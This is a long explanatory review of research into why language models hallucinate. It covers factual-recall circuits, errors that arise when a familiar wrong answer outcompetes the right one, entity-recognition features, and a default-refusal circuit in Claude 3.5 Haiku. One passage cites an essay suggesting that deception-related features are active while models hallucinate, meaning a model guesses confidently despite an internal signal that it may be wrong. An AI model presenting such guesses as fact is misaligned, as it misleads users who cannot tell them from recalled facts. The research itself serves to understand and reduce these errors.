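# Explaining hallucinations from inside language models and using the explanation to design new architectures

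## What is a hallucination, and why look for its cause inside the model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but they sometimes invent a court case, a dosage or a date, and the invention reads just like a correct answer. Researchers call such an error a hallucination. Developers already reduce these errors by changing how they train a model or by letting it search the web. Some researchers are pursuing a less direct approach, which is to find out what goes wrong in the computation inside a model and then design a different kind of model in which this happens less often.

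### Two kinds of error and a disputed word

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Fiction written on request is not a hallucination, and neither is a wrong date that the model marks as a guess.

Whether a statement counts as false depends on what it is compared with. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, define hallucination as fluent output that is factually wrong, nonsensical or unsupported by the context the user provided. This definition covers both errors about a supplied text and errors about the world. If a lawyer pastes in a contract with a 30-day notice period and the model gives 60 days in its summary, the lawyer can find the error by reading the contract. But if the lawyer asks what year a statute came into force without attaching a document, checking the answer requires outside evidence. The two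 standards can conflict. If a model silently corrects a misprinted date in a document, its statement is factually correct but unfaithful to the text.

The difference matters when looking for causes. In the contract case, the right figure was in the input, and the model only had to copy it. In the statute case, the year had to come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call facts stored there parametric knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that some tests use the training data as the standard. A model that repeated a popular myth from that data could pass such a test.

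*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests madness or a failure peculiar to machines. The essay instead compares the model to a student who guesses at an exam answer. It argues that training rewards lucky guesses and does not punish unlucky ones, so models guess by default and decline to answer only because companies later train them to. The claim about unlucky guesses is a little loose, because next-word training does penalise a model for putting high probability on the wrong word. But the essay's main point still holds, because next-word training never gives the model the option of making no prediction.

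The objection works well when a model lacks a fact, but less well when nothing is missing. Bhatia and colleagues gave the model Olmo 2 a prompt in which the speaker is at a concert and sees a bass, then asked whether the bass is a fish. The model answered yes. The essay also says that features related to deception are active in a model while it hallucinates, as if the model had an internal signal that its answer is unlikely to be right. If that is right, then even if we call the error a guess, we can still search inside the model for whatever distinguishes a guess from a recalled fact.

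### How a transformer answers a question

Training begins with random weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. This procedure favors truth only indirectly. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it aims for probable text, which differs from accurate text wherever the training data has errors or gaps. Developers then post-train this base model, using example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn it into an assistant. The model learns to abstain, or decline questions it cannot answer, largely during post-training.

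Training sets the weights, but people choose the architecture, the fixed plan of the computation that uses those weights. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a stack of layers that share one design. When a user types "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", the model processes the question through each layer in turn.

Software cuts the question into tokens and looks up a vector for each, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. From there on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer never replaces that vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, set out in a short formula:

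h_new = h_old + F(h_old)

Here h is the vector at one position and F is the function the layer computes. The vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the sum of the starting vector and one contribution from every layer. Much research on model internals depends on this, because researchers can split the sum to see what each component contributed.

The main components of F are attention heads and feed-forward sublayers. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At the position of "Tower", a head can bring in information from "Eiffel", so the vector there represents that particular landmark rather than towers in general. A feed-forward sublayer (also called an MLP sublayer) transforms the vector at one position, partly by adding information associated with what the vector already represents, which for this landmark might include iron, France and Paris.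 The textbook cites experiments that traced factual associations to feed-forward sublayers in the middle layers. Attention heads in later layers can then copy the city to the last position, where the answer has to appear.

At the end, the model multiplies the last vector by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. "Paris" ranks first, the software appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows which token ranks first at that depth. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that if "Paris" jumps from hundredth place to first at layer 14, the components of that layer are the likely source of the fact.

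If the prompt names a water tower in a village that the training text barely mentions, instead of the Eiffel Tower, the layers add up their contributions as before, but none of them supplies the right place. Softmax still returns probabilities that add up to 1. One town scores higher than the others, and the model abstains only if the opening words of a refusal score higher still. A nearly even spread of probabilities may indicate a weak answer, but the user sees only the finished sentence, which reads the same whether the answer is weak or strong.

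### Tools for looking inside

The residual stream is easy to record, but its numbers are hard to understand because nobody assigned them a meaning. Researchers rely on a few tools to interpret them.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's internal activity. To build one for correctness, a researcher runs the model on several thousand questions, saves the residual stream just before each answer, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict the marks from the saved vectors. The model's weights stay frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions and usually reports its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Even a high score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects,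 because a layer can contain information that has no effect on the output. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the causal gap.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty. A single neuron in a model often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and a model can store more features than it has neurons by giving them almost perpendicular directions, at the price of some interference. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activity vector x as a much longer list c of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Its training minimises

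‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction and the λ term penalises the total strength of the active features, so the choice of λ trades accuracy against sparsity. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and then name it "France", say, or "refusal". The name is their interpretation, and something of x is usually lost in the rebuilding.

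Interventions test cause and effect by removing, replacing or amplifying part of a model's internal activity and observing the output. The replacement version, activation patching, uses a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and an altered one ("The Colosseum is in"). The researcher reruns the altered prompt but replaces one component's activity with its activity from the clean run. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the altered run and 0.68 after the replacement. The patch then recovered (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 75%, of the difference. A value near 100% means that this component alone is enough to restore the answer.

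An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are features, and its edges show how strongly each feature influenced other features and the output. For the question above, a graph might run from a feature for the Eiffel Tower through one for France to the token "Paris". This chain is a candidate for a circuit, which is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers still have to confirm the circuit by intervening on it, and a circuit confirmed on one prompt may not be involved in the next.

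### How to measure hallucination

Researchers need a test with known answers to measure how often a model hallucinates, because none of these tools shows that. One such test, AA-Omniscience from the testing company Artificial Analysis, separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. Jackson and colleagues built it from 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tools, so it can use only its parametric knowledge, and it is told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A second language model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton: 24.8 counts as correct, 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain as not attempted.

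With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, so it can be much higher than the share of all questions the model got wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a version from October 2026 that leaves out questions the best models had mastered, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting has an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on about 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions. It failed to get 32% right, which makes its hallucination rate about 22 / 32, or 69%.

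Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and an index of 54 on the same test, which implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and under 5% incorrectly. It gives fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but also far fewer false ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test.

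Abstaining distorts these scores. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of 0 and an index of 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Other tests measure different errors. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, graders check each piece of work against the source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This test measures the contract error rather than the statute error, so a rate from one test cannot be substituted for a rate from the other.

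### From an internal cause to a new design

Why should anyone expect the study of model internals to bring such numbers down? Van Duijn and colleagues put the hope simply: once researchers understand better how models reach their conclusions, they can improve the models accordingly, for example to reduce hallucinations. Bhatia and colleagues go further. They locate the origins of hallucination in the transformer's design and present their tracing of those origins as groundwork for models that are more reliable by construction. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

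1. Hallucinations have identifiable causes in a model's internal activity.
2. Researchers can find those causes in the models that matter, which are mostly very large.
3. The causes lie in something that the architecture fixes.
4. A design that removes them lowers the error rate at an acceptable cost.

Hallucinations have more than one cause. The errors in the village water tower and concert bass examples need different explanations, and a design that fixes one may not fix the other. Model size is also a difficulty. Bhatia and colleagues compared their method with others on models of 135 million to 9 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). They describe the procedure as computationally intensive and each explanation as specific to one prompt.

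A hallucination can have a cause inside the model that does not come from the model's architecture. Bhatia and colleagues use "architectural" to describe properties that arise from the transformer's basic components and their interactions, as opposed to the particular data it learned from. A faulty circuit in a trained model consists of learned weights, so the same architecture with different training might never develop it. To attribute the fault to the design, researchers would have to find it in transformers with quite different training, and then see it shrink when they change the design and hold the training constant. Bhatia and colleagues have not shown this. They interpret hallucination as a conflict between two computational pathways, but they state that they have not causally isolated those pathways and offer the idea as a testable hypothesis.

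*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* shows how easily architectural causes get mixed with training causes. It lists both next-token prediction and one-directional reading of text as model-related causes. One-directional reading is part of the architecture, but next-token prediction is a training objective, and a completely new architecture could be trained with the same one.

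Some researchers blame the transformer architecture itself. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that self-attention, the operation that attention heads perform, imitates the relations between words without the grounding in lived experience that stabilizes human understanding. They propose "truth-constrained" architectures that would withhold an answer when that grounding is absent. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't identify a component that an engineer could replace. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), which builds on their paper, describes a field divided between those who blame the architecture and those who blame data and incentives to guess. It also draws on a proof that no language model can learn every computable truth, because a language model is a computable function. The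 proof would apply equally to any new architecture that runs on a computer.

If hallucinations turn out to be caused by training, understanding a model's internals could still help developers train it differently or correct it while it runs. Justifying a new architecture would require stronger evidence. Researchers would need to compare it with a transformer trained on the same data with the same amount of compute, and show that it hallucinates less without simply abstaining on questions the transformer would have answered correctly.

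## How does a model recall a fact, and where does recall fail?

If hallucinations have identifiable causes inside a model, short factual questions are the easiest place to look for them. Researchers know the right answer, and the model's first word or two show whether it got the answer right. Experiments since 2022 have also shown in fair detail how models answer such questions correctly, so researchers can look for the point where an error departs from that process.

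### From a name to an answer

When a transformer completes the prompt "The capital of France is", the two positions that matter most are "France", which names the subject, and "is", where the model predicts the next word.

In the early layers, the model works out what the name refers to. It has to combine the two words of "New Zealand" into one country, but "France" is a single word and needs little of this processing. As in the Eiffel Tower example, feed-forward sublayers then add attributes to the subject's vector, here perhaps Europe, the euro, wine and Paris. Meanwhile, information from "capital" about the kind of answer needed moves to the position of "is". Attention heads in later layers then bring the attribute that fits from "France" to "is", so "Paris" ranks first.

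Word order helps explain why the model adds so many attributes it will not need. The vector at each position can draw only on the text up to that point. In "France has its capital in", the model has to add attributes at "France" before it processes "capital", the word that determines which attribute is needed.

### How researchers found the pathway

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found the first part of this pathway using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's name. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Finally, they repeated the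 noisy run, restoring one internal vector at a time to its value from the first run, and measured how much the probability rose.

Restoring vectors at the last word of the prompt helped, as expected, because the answer has to come from there. Meng and colleagues also discovered a second site, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring one clean vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at that site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

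They proposed that these sublayers work like a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject goes in as a key and facts about the subject come out. To test the idea, they rewrote facts. Let W be the second weight matrix of one such sublayer, k the key for the Space Needle, and v an output vector that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The edit is

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C is a matrix summarising the keys the sublayer usually receives, and Λ is a vector proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the output they want and the one the old weights give. The formula makes W_new return exactly v for the key k while disturbing other keys as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the original.

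So one sublayer can control an answer, but that doesn't prove the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues showed that edits can also change a fact when made in places where tracing does not locate it, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

Geva and colleagues therefore studied how the information moves. For GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they took about 1,200 queries that each model answered correctly and blocked attention between chosen positions across several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about what the prompt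 asks for therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

To see what the subject's vector contained, they also used the logit lens to list its 50 highest-ranked tokens and measured what share of them occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to almost half. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward sublayers early in the model cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

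The final step relied mainly on attention. In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention sublayer added to the last position a vector in which the model's eventual answer ranked first, compared with 31% for feed-forward sublayers. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads had selected it from many candidates. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked the subject to the answer, so some attention heads store facts as well as copy information.

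Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is only approximate in early layers. The blocking experiments do not depend on it and are stronger evidence.

### Names of more than one word

None of this shows how a model combines separate words into a representation of a subject. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had a model describe its own intermediate vectors. They ran a name through the model and took the vector at the name's last token from one layer. They then wrote a second prompt that listed a few other names with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder, and replaced the placeholder's vector with the one they had taken. The model continued the pattern by describing whatever the inserted vector represented.

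For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions from Vicuna 13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, changed from layer to layer:

| Layer the vector came from | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title of queens and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

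In the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector at the last word, "Wales", gradually combines information from the earlier words. Before layer 6 it represents a country or a title, so it is of little use for looking up facts about Diana. A transformer repeats this process every time the name appears, and Engram, a later memory design, builds on this observation.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a set of factual questions, and scored each description by its overlap with Wikipedia's. Scores rose over roughly the first five layers and then slowly declined, possibly because traces of the placeholder interfered. The least popular subjects scored much lower. A low score could mean that the model failed to identify the subject, or that it identified the subject but had little to write. The layers after the insertion also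 add information, so a good description doesn't prove that all of its content was in the vector.

### A less tidy picture

Later experiments have largely confirmed the two sites but found their roles less clearly separate. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, feed-forward sublayers mattered most at the end of the subject's name and attention just before the answer, but recall was more spread out in the mask-filling models.

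Other transformers differ more in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward sublayers were central to factual recall in GPT-based models, while recall in Qwen-based models depended more on attention. Both families stack attention and feed-forward sublayers, so the basic transformer architecture does not by itself determine where a model stores its facts.

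Recall is also partly redundant. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced how facts enter the vector of a name and found that the layers involved need not be adjacent and partly duplicate one another's work. This complicates any experiment that switches a component off, because if another layer takes over and the model still answers correctly, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the first component did nothing.

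Many facts also depend on a condition, as who leads a country depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts that name a date in four open-weight models and found two parallel routes. In one, the date changes the subject's vector before attention heads read it. In the other, the last position receives the date directly, and feed-forward sublayers there use it to favor the answer that was right at the time. Most queries use both routes, and their contributions add up. A model can get such a question wrong because it lacks the right fact or because it picks one that was true at a different time.

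### Missing attributes and wrong selections

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) divided errors in this way in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They gave about 80,000 fill-in prompts to three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters and checked the highest-ranked capitalised token. They counted any wrong token as a hallucination because the set-up did not let the models abstain.

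For each error, they checked the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama-2) in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it, and called this an extraction error. They called the remaining errors enrichment errors, because the model had never retrieved the needed attribute.

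| Model | Correct answers | Enrichment errors (share of all errors) | Extraction errors (share of all errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

By this measure, the right answer was available internally in more than three quarters of Llama-2's errors. The exact shares should be treated with caution because they depend on the choice of a 1% cutoff, the logit lens used to measure it is approximate, and the scheme sorts every error into one of two types whether or not it fits. The cutoff is also generous, since an answer ranked 300th among 32,000 tokens counts as retrieved.

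Yu and colleagues also added noise to the subject's input vectors until the model preferred the right answer, then swapped the outputs of single components between the wrong run and the corrected one. The swaps with the largest effect involved feed-forward sublayers in the lower layers for enrichment errors and attention in the upper layers for extraction errors. These results are causal evidence about errors, whereas the studies that established the pathway concentrated on facts the models knew.

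Extraction and enrichment errors also behave differently. In extraction errors, the subject had a strong association with the right answer (1.17 on a measure of similarity between input vectors) but a stronger one with the wrong answer (1.69). Both associations were weaker in enrichment errors, at 0.47 for the right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one. Extraction errors were easier to overturn, since the wrong answer survived 45% of the noise samples, compared with 86% for enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues also write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors. But the average entropy they report is slightly lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76), which suggests the opposite, and a user could not tell the two types apart by the model's uncertainty.

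The earlier example of the water tower in an obscure village would be an enrichment error. Another mechanism determines whether the model then guesses or abstains. An enrichment error could mean either that the weights lack the fact or that the model failed to recall it.

Recall can also fail when a model has the knowledge but it ends up in the wrong place. Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 46 two-step questions whose steps Vicuna 13B could answer separately, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. The model answered only 20% of the combined questions correctly, and 36% when asked to reason step by step. Accuracy rose to 50% when they moved the internal vector at the end of the inner phrase (the company) to the end of the outer one (who runs it), without adding knowledge. The 50% figure is optimistic because they counted a question as solved if any combination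 of layers worked, and they knew in advance where each phrase began and ended.

### Is there a layer of no return?

If recall goes wrong in stages, there may be a layer after which the model can no longer recover. Bhatia and colleagues designed Distributional Semantics Tracing to look for it. The method builds a map of concepts at each layer, with links whose strength it estimates partly by altering the prompt and patching internal vectors. It then compares the links that fit the prompt with all the active ones:

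DSS = total strength of links that fit the context / total strength of all active links

The Distributional Semantics Strength (DSS) score is near 1 when the right interpretation dominates. Bhatia and colleagues mark the layer where the score starts to fall, the layer where the wrong interpretation becomes stronger than the right one, and a "commitment layer" after which the score stays low. In one test of Qwen 3, the word "bank" appears in a passage about a river. A concept of money begins to compete with the right meaning at layer 15 and dominates by layer 28. In another test, the prompt describes the technology entrepreneur Elon Ganor, and the model answers "Elon Musk".

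Across the paper's tests, DSS and the hallucination rate (here, the share of wrong answers) had a correlation of −0.863. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because another version of the paper replaces DSS with a differently defined score and reports the same correlation to three decimals. Two different measures would hardly ever agree so exactly. The replacement score, which measures how closely the model's vector aligns with fitting and unfitting concepts, also comes from the last layer, at the position where the answer appears. The vector there nearly determines the output, so a low score would accompany wrong answers whatever their cause.

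The commitment layer has a similar problem, because Bhatia and colleagues define it by a score that stays low on an undisturbed run. To show that the error had become unavoidable, they would need to restore the right interpretation after that layer and find that the answer stayed wrong. Their maps may still be useful descriptions. The method averaged 0.71 on a measure of how faithfully an explanation reflects what the model did, higher than the ten alternatives they tried.

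### When common associations outweigh true ones

The Musk error suggests an explanation that needs no special layer: the model has read far more about Musk. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*. Their unit is the subsequence, a set of tokens that appear in order but not necessarily side by side. They measure how strongly a subsequence s in the prompt is associated with a phrase o in the output:

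Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output, given s in input) / P(o in output) ]

A positive value means that s makes o more likely. If the subsequences act independently, their scores add up. When two phrases are otherwise equally common, the model hallucinates if the false phrase has a higher total than the true one. In one example with OLMo-7B, the prompt describes a successful singer born in New York, and the answer begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model tends towards Elton John. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John more likely, because he wrote songs for the film and the word "never" has little effect on the association.

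To find the subsequence behind a given error, Sun and colleagues generated 512 variants of the prompt by swapping random tokens for similar ones, and searched for the tokens whose presence best predicted the false phrase. They then kept only those tokens, up to half the length of the prompt, and filled the gaps in four ways, including with random tokens. On average across seven kinds of task, OLMo-7B repeated the falsehood 42.5% of the time and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated it 46.5% of the time. With tokens chosen by the best rival method, the rates were 27.5% and 19.8%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. When asked to summarise a research paper from its link, it described a different, much more famous paper, and it did so again when fragments of the link appeared among random text.

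These experiments establish that words in the prompt affect words in the answer, but they don't identify a component inside the model that produces the effect. Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent subsequences as nearly separate directions and attach outputs to them, but their proof doesn't show whether trained models do so. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for overlapping phrases such as "New York" and "born in New York".

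The evidence that the associations come from training data is correlational. OLMo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues searched about 400 million documents for each trigger and counted how often the false phrase appeared with it. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. They expect this because common combinations change the weights more during training, while rare ones have little effect. Training a second model on text without the misleading combinations would directly test whether those combinations cause the errors.

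### Where the accounts agree

Yu, Bhatia, Sun and their colleagues all describe cases in which a familiar wrong answer outcompetes a less familiar right one. In extraction errors, the wrong answer has the stronger association, as Sun and colleagues' theory would predict. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from earlier research, that hallucinations can come from failures to retrieve, compare or apply knowledge as well as from gaps in it.

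This agreement complicates the case for new architectures. Associations that depend on how often phrases occur together come from the training text, so a new design trained on the same text might learn them too. The slow assembly of names is a better candidate for an architectural cause, because every transformer starts from separate tokens and needs several layers to combine them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed that this assembly takes several layers, but they did not show that it causes hallucinations.

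The mix of causes also varies with the type of question. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared errors by Gemma 2 models on two tests. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the models mainly failed to suppress misleading content. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, they failed to combine relevant knowledge into an answer.

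The components responsible for an error are harder to find outside short factual questions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examined models that operate websites and sometimes try to use a page element that does not exist. Almost no attention head or feed-forward sublayer had much effect alone. Intervening on layers 22 to 24 together corrected 8.9% of the hallucinated choices but spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. The list of available actions in the prompt contributed to the errors, but the researchers could not determine which part of it did. A list of buttons and links has no substitution as clean as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in a factual question.

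## How does a model choose between answering and saying it does not know?

An enrichment error leaves a model without the fact it needs. The model may then invent an answer or reply "I don't know", depending largely on the first word of the reply. Researchers have looked for what influences this choice at the name of the subject, which the model may or may not recognise, and at the end of the prompt, where the model scores the possible first words.

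### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, started with the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They had two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, complete sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They admit that these labels are rough, since a model can guess a fact correctly or get the few tested facts wrong about an entity it otherwise knows well.

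They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and used existing sparse autoencoders to rewrite it as features. Each feature got a score for how well it picked out unknown names:

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature's score for unknown names is the fraction of unknown names it fires on minus the fraction of known names it fires on, so a feature that fires on every unknown name and no known one scores 1. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. Each feature was ranked by its lowest score across the four types of entity, to find features that were not specific to films or athletes. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers, and in the smaller model the scores peaked around layer 9. One feature responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", a non-existent film called *20 Angry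 Men* and a non-existent Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

To see whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues moved to the chat version of the model and added a feature's direction d to the residual stream, starting at the last token of the name:

x_new = x + αd

Amplifying the unknown-name feature in this way made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, whatever their type. The model also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Amplifying the known-name feature only slightly reduced refusals overall, but it could make the model invent facts. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but after the intervention it called him a professional baseball player and gave a birth date.

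In these additions, α was about twice the length of the residual vector, so the added direction outweighed everything else at that position. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in a different experiment. They altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. Because this change adds nothing to the model's activity, it is better evidence than the additions that the model normally uses the feature. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

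The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that next-word training already teaches the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training reuses this distinction to control when the model declines to answer. This is plausible because predicting text about a familiar person requires handling the name differently from a stranger's.

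These features also affect recall. The attention heads that copy attributes from a name to the end of the prompt attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to a known name, these heads attended less to that name. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it has stored and be more likely to decline to answer.

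Asking the model what it knows is a poor substitute for reading these features. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the smaller Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and amplifying the features changed this only slightly. Another feature, active just before the reply, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but this result is more about detecting errors than about the decision to abstain.

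### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in the company's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In one test, they used the name Michael Batkin, which the model does not recognise. When they gave the model plain text to continue, rather than a conversation, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. When a user asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

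The attribution graph for the start of that apology contains two competing routes. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards apologising and, in this case, has the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model declines by default and answers only if something switches that default off. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the tendency to decline.

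For Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. In tests of this mechanism, amplifying the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

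The circuit can also misfire. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson, but several were weakly active for Karpathy and suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers inhibited those "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

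In this account, the model recognized Karpathy's name, and this switched off its default refusal even though it could not reliably recall a paper he had written. With the refusal off, the model was likely to guess a well-known paper in his field. The circuit helps explain why a model answers at all, and the tendency to produce familiar wrong answers helps explain which false answer it gives.

The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and some did not work as predicted. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude decline, whereas amplifying a similar feature in Gemma stopped it from answering questions about famous people. In a later review with researchers from four other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues caution that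 attribution graphs do not directly reveal general algorithms. It is not known how many false citations arise in the same way as the Karpathy error.

### Other influences on the decision

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one commercial model, and attempts to find the same circuit elsewhere have had mixed results. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports a partial replication in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. It identifies 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. Amplifying them to twice their normal strength on the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. But a set of features that large probably includes some for basketball itself, so the intervention may have transferred Jordan's sport rather than a general signal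 of recognition. The random sports that Claude named for Batkin are better evidence for such a signal.

Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features lowered it about as much. The author suggests that recognition in Gemma is spread over thousands of features rather than concentrated in a compact circuit. The base model also did not tend to decline by default, which is unsurprising without post-training and fits the idea that post-training creates this default.

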